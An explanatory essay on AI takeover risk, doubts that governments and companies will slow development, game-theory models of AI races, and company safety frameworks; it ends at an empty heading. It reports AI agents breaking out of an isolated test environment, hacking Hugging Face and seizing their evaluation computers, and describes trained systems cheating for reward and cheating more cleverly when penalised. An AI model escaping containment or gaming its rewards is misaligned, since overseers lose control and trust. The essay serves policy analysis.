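# Will governments and AI companies act in time? Why many AI risk researchers doubt it, and how the doubt shapes their strategy

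## The measures proposed and the doubt that they will be taken

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to kill humanity or permanently take away human control over the future. Many of those who think this could well happen also expect that companies and governments will not do what is needed to prevent it. This pessimism about the response is separate from the fear of AI itself, and it affects what researchers work on and what advocates ask for.

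Paul Christiano expressed both beliefs in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for ways to keep AI systems under control, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Until 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the lectures, he said an AI takeover would be roughly a coin flip if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way. He hopes the real risk is much lower, because he does not expect them to move at the very fastest pace. But even with realistic policy responses, he said, the risk "remains exceptionally high". He gave no figure for that risk, and he warned that all estimates in this area are subjective, because there is no model to calculate them from and no set of past cases to compare them with.

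A few days later, he gave more specific near-term estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks the risk of takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers move as fast as they can. He also thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, arrives within a year if nobody slows down.

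### What people fear, and why time matters

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. Even if they did not, he would consider it the end of human self-determination.

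The usual explanation of how this could happen is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system by setting it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards whatever scored well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Christiano argues that this produces systems that pursue high scores, and cheating is one way to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

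In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He notes two exceptions, both large: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) shares the general worry but lists several ways a worse version could still end well. For example, the AI could get its reward and lose interest in further control, or humans could notice before the damage became irreversible. He suspects that many people simply don't believe such an incident could escalate, and that this explains much of the disagreement.

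If research can solve misalignment, it matters a great deal when it does so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used to doubt the value of slowing down because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023 the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour, so researchers would have learned little about it by studying them. Current models do show it, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

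Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that it would help a lot if AI systems soon did alignment research themselves, and did it fast, but points out that they would need time too. He uses "capability restraint" to mean slowing, steering or halting development when safety requires it. Some people oppose restraint while admitting that there are realistic scenarios in which only restraint would save humanity. Carlsmith says that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. This argument will not persuade someone who denies that such scenarios are realistic.

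### Three levels of measure

A frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, can take some safety measures alone, but these cover only its own models. It can publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards), and it can hold a model back. Anthropic has promised ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei says the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

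National law can bind every company in a country. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would slow development without stopping it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation would include risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. It might also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

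Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stronger measures in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that courts could force an offending company to dissolve.

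The two proposals differ in severity and in what a regulator would have to assess. A checkpoint works only if somebody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, say that nobody can yet do this reliably, and that case-by-case approval could therefore end up authorising dangerous work. A compute ceiling limits how much compute may go into a training run. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run models. The ceiling avoids part of the difficulty because a regulator could enforce it by measuring compute, without judging whether the model is dangerous.

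The third level is an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. Here too, people who sound alike want different things. Amodei asks for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a US–China deal to slow development. Development would still be fast. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a world in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a halt, which its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), presents as the only acceptable answer to the risk of takeover. MIRI says the draft centres on limits to the scale of AI training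 and also restricts some kinds of AI research. Any such deal also needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

### What pessimism about the response is

Pessimism about the response is the expectation that companies and governments will not take the measures needed to prevent catastrophe in time. Two people can make the same political forecast and still differ in how pessimistic they are, because they disagree about which measures are needed. Suppose both predict that Congress will pass something like Amodei's five principles and that no treaty will follow. Someone who thinks checkpoints are enough should find this encouraging, while the drafters at MIRI would find it close to useless.

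This pessimism is separate from the belief that alignment is technically hard. Christiano also holds that belief, and says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create". But someone could think alignment is extremely hard and still trust governments to halt development until it is solved, or think two careful years would be plenty and expect nobody to allow that much time.

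Someone can doubt that these measures will be taken without thinking doom is likely. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2023) sees a nontrivial chance that humanity would get lucky and avoid AI takeover even in what he calls a "minimal-dignity" future, where efforts to reduce the risk barely grow. (The phrase echoes "Death with Dignity", a post by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

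Fatalists go further than pessimists and think that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and so do most of the pessimists, who would otherwise have little reason to give lectures and draft treaties. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that the new Congress will pass strong enough rules, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* he lists four things it could do immediately and urges people to draft better laws for later.

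Some people expect little drastic action and are glad of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policy, and that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their forecast of what governments will do could still match a pessimist's exactly. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a prediction about the response with a judgement that the response would be a mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence.

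### What an overall risk estimate already contains

People often state their view of AI risk as a single percentage. That figure already includes a guess about how governments and AI companies will respond, as a simple calculation shows.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted possible futures by political will, that is, by how much cost decision-makers are ready to bear, and to impose, for the sake of safety. He put the risk of takeover at 7% in the future with the most political will and at 75% in the one with almost none. These are conditional estimates: each says how large the risk is if a certain response happens. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only those two futures are possible (Greenblatt has three more in between). Then

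overall risk = (chance of the strong response × 7%) + (chance of almost none × 75%).

Someone who gives the strong response a 90% chance gets an overall risk of about 14%. The risk rises to 41% at even odds and to 68% at a 10% chance. The three people behind these figures agree on every technical question and differ only about politics.

The 14% estimate is as low as it is only because its holder expects drastic measures, so it would be a mistake to cite it in a policy argument as evidence that such measures are unnecessary. Christiano's coin flip and his "significantly more" than 10% for the coming year both assume maximum speed, while his plain 10% is an overall estimate that includes his guess about precautions. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that nobody slows down, so dividing the 10% by it would not give the chance of losing control once superintelligence exists.

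### The argument in five premises

Pessimists rarely write their case out in full. It comes to roughly this:

1. **The needed measures are costly.** Christiano expects that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would be "very costly and painful". A company that waits gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and everyone waits longer for the medical benefits that Amodei hopes for.
2. **Companies will not take them alone.** Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that the heads of AI companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things".
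3. **Governments will not impose them in time.** US legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. By Wiblin's count an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 and at least 250. They would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.
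4. **Rival states will not agree on them.** Each side fears that the other would build superintelligence first, or, in a variant Christiano stresses, steal it.
5. **No incident will change this soon enough.** A warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe, might make leaders willing to pay the costs, but it may come too late or not at all.

The first premise explains the next three, but the conclusion could be true without it, because governments also fail to take measures that require little of them when they don't believe in the danger or are busy with something else.

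The importance of the second, third and fourth premises depends on which measure is needed. If only an international halt would be enough, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth. It would still hold if China refused to join, even if every American company behaved admirably and Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill. If good national rules in the United States would be enough, the fourth premise hardly matters, but the argument needs both the second and the third, because companies could adopt the same safeguards without a law. If Congress passed a law that was too weak, the third premise would be false but the conclusion would still hold. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told reporters that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

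These premises are not independent, because the same few people turn up at every level. Suppose that action at any one of the three levels would be enough, and that each has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one level acts is 49% if the levels are independent and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. The real chance is probably in between. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, made up of company heads and political leaders, could slow development if they agreed to. His complaint about company heads is also less damning than it sounds, because someone who refuses to stop alone may be willing to stop if everyone else does.

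The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, because the three before it describe only current political will. Wiblin guesses that winning over Trump, or a supermajority against him, will take a demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack. He also thinks that willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times what it is today. But the premise is too narrow as worded, because support can also grow without a malfunction. One of the two events that Wiblin thinks have done most to build support in Congress was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. A pessimist therefore also has to expect that this kind of persuasion won't happen on a large enough scale.

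## Whether competition makes restraint irrational

Two of the five premises, that companies will not act alone and that rival states will not agree, usually rest on the same argument. Anyone who slows down for safety will be overtaken by someone who doesn't, so slowing down only changes who builds the dangerous system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if the race is tight, any arms-control deal on superintelligence seems "extremely unstable", because the temptation to break it is too great. If he is right, even a leader who fears extinction does better by racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as a typical example of the view it argues against.

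In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the claim by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every state keeps racing. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster, so this result is almost automatic. Models that include disaster produce more varied results.

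### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known of these is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

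A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

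*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

In this model, competition reduces safety but usually doesn't eliminate it. As teams drop precautions, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner of a very careless race will probably cause a disaster. The result depends heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters in the race. When μ is high, skill decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners, but when it is close to zero, skill hardly matters and every team abandons all precautions.

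Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, and more teams generally raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

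The researchers were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the team just behind it, and it can maintain a safety level equal to the gap between them divided by the level of enmity. A close race is therefore very dangerous when everybody can see that it is close. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls by half, the safety level doubles to 0.6, because a less hostile runner-up would rather lose to a careful leader than win by being careless.

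*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which reviews later models, reports that making capabilities public reduces risk except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend secrecy based on the earlier model. The paper also describes a result by Stafford and Trager: a leader who is far enough ahead may benefit from sharing some technology with the laggard if the laggard leaves the race in return.

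In the 2013 model, teams choose how careful to be while racing, but they cannot leave the race or wait. The researchers do mention that agreements might let teams escape the worst outcomes. The model is therefore decent evidence that races reduce safety, but much weaker evidence about whether rivals who fear disaster would have to race at all.

### Carlsmith's stag hunt

According to Carlsmith, people who see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma usually have two reasons in mind. Each side expects its own AI to be safer than its rival's, and each wants to be the winner if catastrophe doesn't happen. Both are good reasons for a country to rush when its rival is rushing. But when the rival is holding back, rushing greatly increases the danger, so a country may prefer to hold back too, for entirely selfish reasons.

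Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. Hunting the stag together and catching rabbits separately are therefore both stable outcomes, and both hunters prefer the stag.

Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. What a country should do also depends on how much it values the world that survivors would live in. Carlsmith doesn't give these values, so the ones here are illustrative: 1 for an order led by your own country, 0.7 for a shared order, 0.4 for one led by the rival, and 0 for extinction. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of building superintelligence first.

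Rushing alone is then worth 50% × 1 = 0.50. Letting the rival rush alone is worth 40% × 0.4 = 0.16. If both rush, the outcome is worth the average of those two values, 0.33. If both hold back, it is worth 90% × 0.7 = 0.63.

| Value to your country | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A government does best to match its rival, rushing if the rival rushes and holding back if the rival holds back. Self-interest is reason enough to hold back in that case, without a treaty or public spirit. This assumes that the rival's payoffs mirror the government's own, which means each thinks its own project is the safer one. They can't both be right, but two governments could easily hold these beliefs.

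If the values stay the same but the two racing risks fall, to 20% when you build first and 30% when the rival does, rushing alone is worth 0.80, more than the 0.63 from holding back together. If the rival rushes, rushing gives you 0.54 and holding back gives you 0.28. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 0.54 when they could have had 0.63. With these values, rushing alone becomes better than holding back together when the risk from your own project falls below 37%, since at 37% rushing alone is worth exactly 0.63.

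Two governments with the same values and options can therefore face different games because their beliefs about alignment differ. A government that believed there was a 20% chance of extinction would still be in the prisoner's dilemma, even though that risk is appalling by any ordinary standard.

The game also depends on how much a slowdown reduces the risk. Suppose Carlsmith's 50% and 60% stay the same, but holding back together lowers the risk only to 30% instead of 10%. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 from rushing alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Anyone who doubts that alignment researchers could make good use of extra time therefore has less reason to expect a stag hunt.

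Carlsmith mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which slowing down is the only rational choice. This could happen if your rushing adds to the danger already created by the rival's. Suppose both projects get built, each can cause extinction, and they fail independently. Humanity then survives with probability 50% × 40% = 20%. Multiplied by 0.7, the average value of the two possible winners' orders, this gives 0.14, which is less than the 0.16 from letting the rival rush alone. The margin is narrow and depends on the failures being independent, but two companies that train their models in similar ways would probably run into similar problems.

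### How high the risk has to be

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the basic argument several years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. Building is always the better move. She then changes one rule so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything, which means that having a rival is no longer a reason to build.

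Grace's third version lies halfway between the first two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. A side that builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, while neither side loses anything if both refrain. If the other side builds, a side loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by refraining. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. With her stakes, the ordinary arms race returns once the chance of destruction drops below 45%. Grace admits that she made the numbers up. She argues that nobody should assume an arms race without checking what the numbers are.

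*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule for where the switch comes. Take a world in which nobody builds as the starting point. Let *W* be how much better winning would be and *D* how much worse doom would be. A prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt when the risk of doom rises above

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. (In the two-country example, holding back together is worth 0.63. Winning adds 0.37 and extinction takes away all 0.63, so the threshold is again 37%.) The post calls nine times a conservative guess and concludes that, given the risks they have stated publicly, several heads of AI companies should already want a mutual pause.

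That conclusion depends on *W*, and people disagree about *W* as much as they do about the risk. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live indefinitely. For that leader, winning could be nearly as good as doom would be bad, and the threshold would be close to 50%. If losing is not very bad and the risk is very low, both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause, which would leave them nothing to negotiate.

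Grace also objects to the assumption that safety work benefits only the side that does it. In another of her models, a side that works hard on safety also makes its rival's AI much safer, because the rival can use the results. That benefit can outweigh the reduced chance of winning, since losing to a fairly safe rival may be better than winning with an unsafe AI. In an article for Time, she adds that "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

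The companies say they are racing and behave accordingly, but this doesn't prove that racing is in their interest, because people can compete fiercely for a prize that isn't worth having. Grace returned to this issue in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She concedes that her position sounds absurd, like pointing at a room full of chess champions, all playing hard, and saying that it isn't a chess tournament.

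### How much trust restraint needs

Hunter Ash, another writer quoted in the forum post, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, but building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it. A country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival secretly finishes first, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is well above 50%.

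The formula above doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With Carlsmith's risks and the illustrative values, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 57%. If a world run by the rival is worth nothing instead of 0.4, the figure rises to 66%. A government that is deeply suspicious of its rival might never reach that level of trust, so the formula only partly answers Ash's worry.

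Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the level is within reach for the United States and China. They argue against racing from two assumptions held by people who want the US to race, without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

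If both hold, they argue, a race is dangerous in three ways. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack the data centres first, and if it can steal the technology instead, the leader gains little. An AI that could defeat every military on Earth could also defeat the state that built it, and the rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control succeeded, the few people who held it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend.

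Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore believe verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

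But the paper also gives an example in which a state would build. Suppose the US is on the verge of building superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If the US cares only about survival, it builds. It would wait only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, which means being more than 90% sure of China's restraint. The difference between 11% and 90% comes from the stakes, which nobody has measured. Calling the situation a trust dilemma implies that trust could be enough, but doesn't specify how much trust states would need.

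### Many players and hidden progress

The frontier has more than two competitors. Suppose a company has five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them racing would undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. To be 57% sure that all five will hold back, the company has to be about 89% sure of each one. This makes restraint look fragile, but the calculation assumes that each company decides only once, without seeing what the others do.

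In reality, companies can watch each other and respond. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, have built two models of this. In one, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology that may at some point wipe out both of them, and a firm that stops cannot restart. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, as long as the risk eventually outweighs the gains. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to any number of firms, because the remaining firms see each one stop, until the last has no reason to go on.

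The result changes if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. When monitoring is poor enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational and not the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With middling trust, both immediate stopping and disaster are possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

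The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger grows with the distance between the leading firm's technology and what safety research can handle. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end permanently. The model compares two patterns, racing and keeping pace with safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, either can be stable when it is moderate, and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. The lesson is the same as in Carlsmith's example, but here it holds even for firms with no concern for humanity. It still requires that they know how high the danger is.

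In this model, secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before the other firm reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2013. In their model, the teams make a single choice, so knowing that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating.

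Neither economic model involves real people, who may not weigh risks as coolly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the risk fell on the individual player, and someone who is losing may gamble with their own stake more readily than with everyone's life.

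### When one side denies the danger

A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't always lead rational players to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits everyone. In that race, a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational players go ahead with a project that has a negative expected value. This result is largely consistent with the stag hunt. A player that is sure its rival will go ahead (the column of the first payoff table where the rival rushes) faces the catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so the danger gives it little reason to stop alone.

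Disbelief in the risk could make a rival certain to rush. On the same illustrative values, a government that thinks there is no risk of extinction expects 1 from rushing alone and 0.7 from a shared order. If the other side rushes, it expects 0.7 from rushing too and 0.4 from holding back. So it rushes in either case. It doesn't want a deal either, because both sides rushing is worth 0.7 to it, the same as both holding back, and any loss from slowing down would make the deal worse than rushing. The other government still believes in Carlsmith's 50% and 60%. It expects its rival to rush, so it rushes as well, because rushing is worth 0.33 to it and holding back only 0.16, even though it thinks there is a 55% chance that everyone will die.

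Carlsmith acknowledges that such an actor would make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this case out by assuming that states are well informed. A pessimist can therefore accept the whole argument for the stag hunt and still expect a race, because some of the people in charge don't believe in the danger.

Such a government could come to want a deal without becoming as frightened as its rival. If it put the risks at 20% and 30%, it would want one but would also want to cheat, so the deal would need penalties. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could be strong enough when survival is at stake. The government would have no wish to cheat only if it put the risk from its own project above 37%, and then it would mainly need assurance that the other side was holding back too.

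## Whether AI companies will restrain themselves

Game theory doesn't rule out restraint by rival companies. The second premise, that no company will hold back alone, is partly a claim about how companies behave, and by the end of 2026 it could be tested against their record. The companies have written most of their promises into their safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises that if tests show a new model has crossed a threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place before proceeding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises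 not to release such a model until its safeguards have made the risk of severe harm small enough.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that would let an expert develop a new biological threat comparable to the worst known ones. Models at that level need safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

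OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. He or his appointee can decide even if the group withholds its advice, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, which it reviews at least once a year. The company's own leaders and directors therefore control how strictly its promises bind it.

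Voluntary safety frameworks can still be useful. A company that has announced what it will do at a threshold looks bad if it does something else, and it has a reason to build the safeguards early. Anthropic considers this kind of pressure one of its framework's successes.

### The clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes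 it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions OpenAI must meet.

The conditions make more sense for some dangers than for others. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI adds little danger by relaxing its own safeguards against them. This reasoning doesn't apply to misalignment, because a rival's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape. And being more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no protection.

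Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but says it was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

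The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large at the threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses it make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review, but it does not promise to stop at that threshold.

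That threshold may not be far off. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of this was due to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold use different baselines, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

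An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would go beyond its own plans:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
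| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that worries pessimists most. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case.

The first two rows are close to what a player in a stag hunt should do. But Anthropic wants strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, so a single secretive company could release it from the promise in the second row. OpenAI starts from the strict rule and may relax it after a rival's release, while Anthropic starts from the looser rule and tightens it only when it has good evidence about its rivals. This difference matters a lot when companies can't see much of what the others are doing, because Anthropic's starting rule allows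 it to continue. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises the frameworks for a different reason. He thinks they concentrate on preventing accidents inside one company and include very little about how several companies would respond together if prevention failed. His paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't score the companies. It also describes their policies as having firm commitments to halt, which is no longer true of Anthropic's. But he is right that a clause letting one company lower its safeguards because another has done so coordinates companies only in relaxing their commitments.

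Mengesha's most useful evidence comes from experiments modelled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster that strikes if the fund falls short of a threshold. When players don't know the threshold, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement to make a strong argument, and the company concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one. That flexibility probably helps Anthropic's staff deal with surprises, but it also makes it harder for a rival to predict when Anthropic would stop.

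To fix this, Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies would file their if-then plans and post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on them. He expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

### What the companies did in 2026

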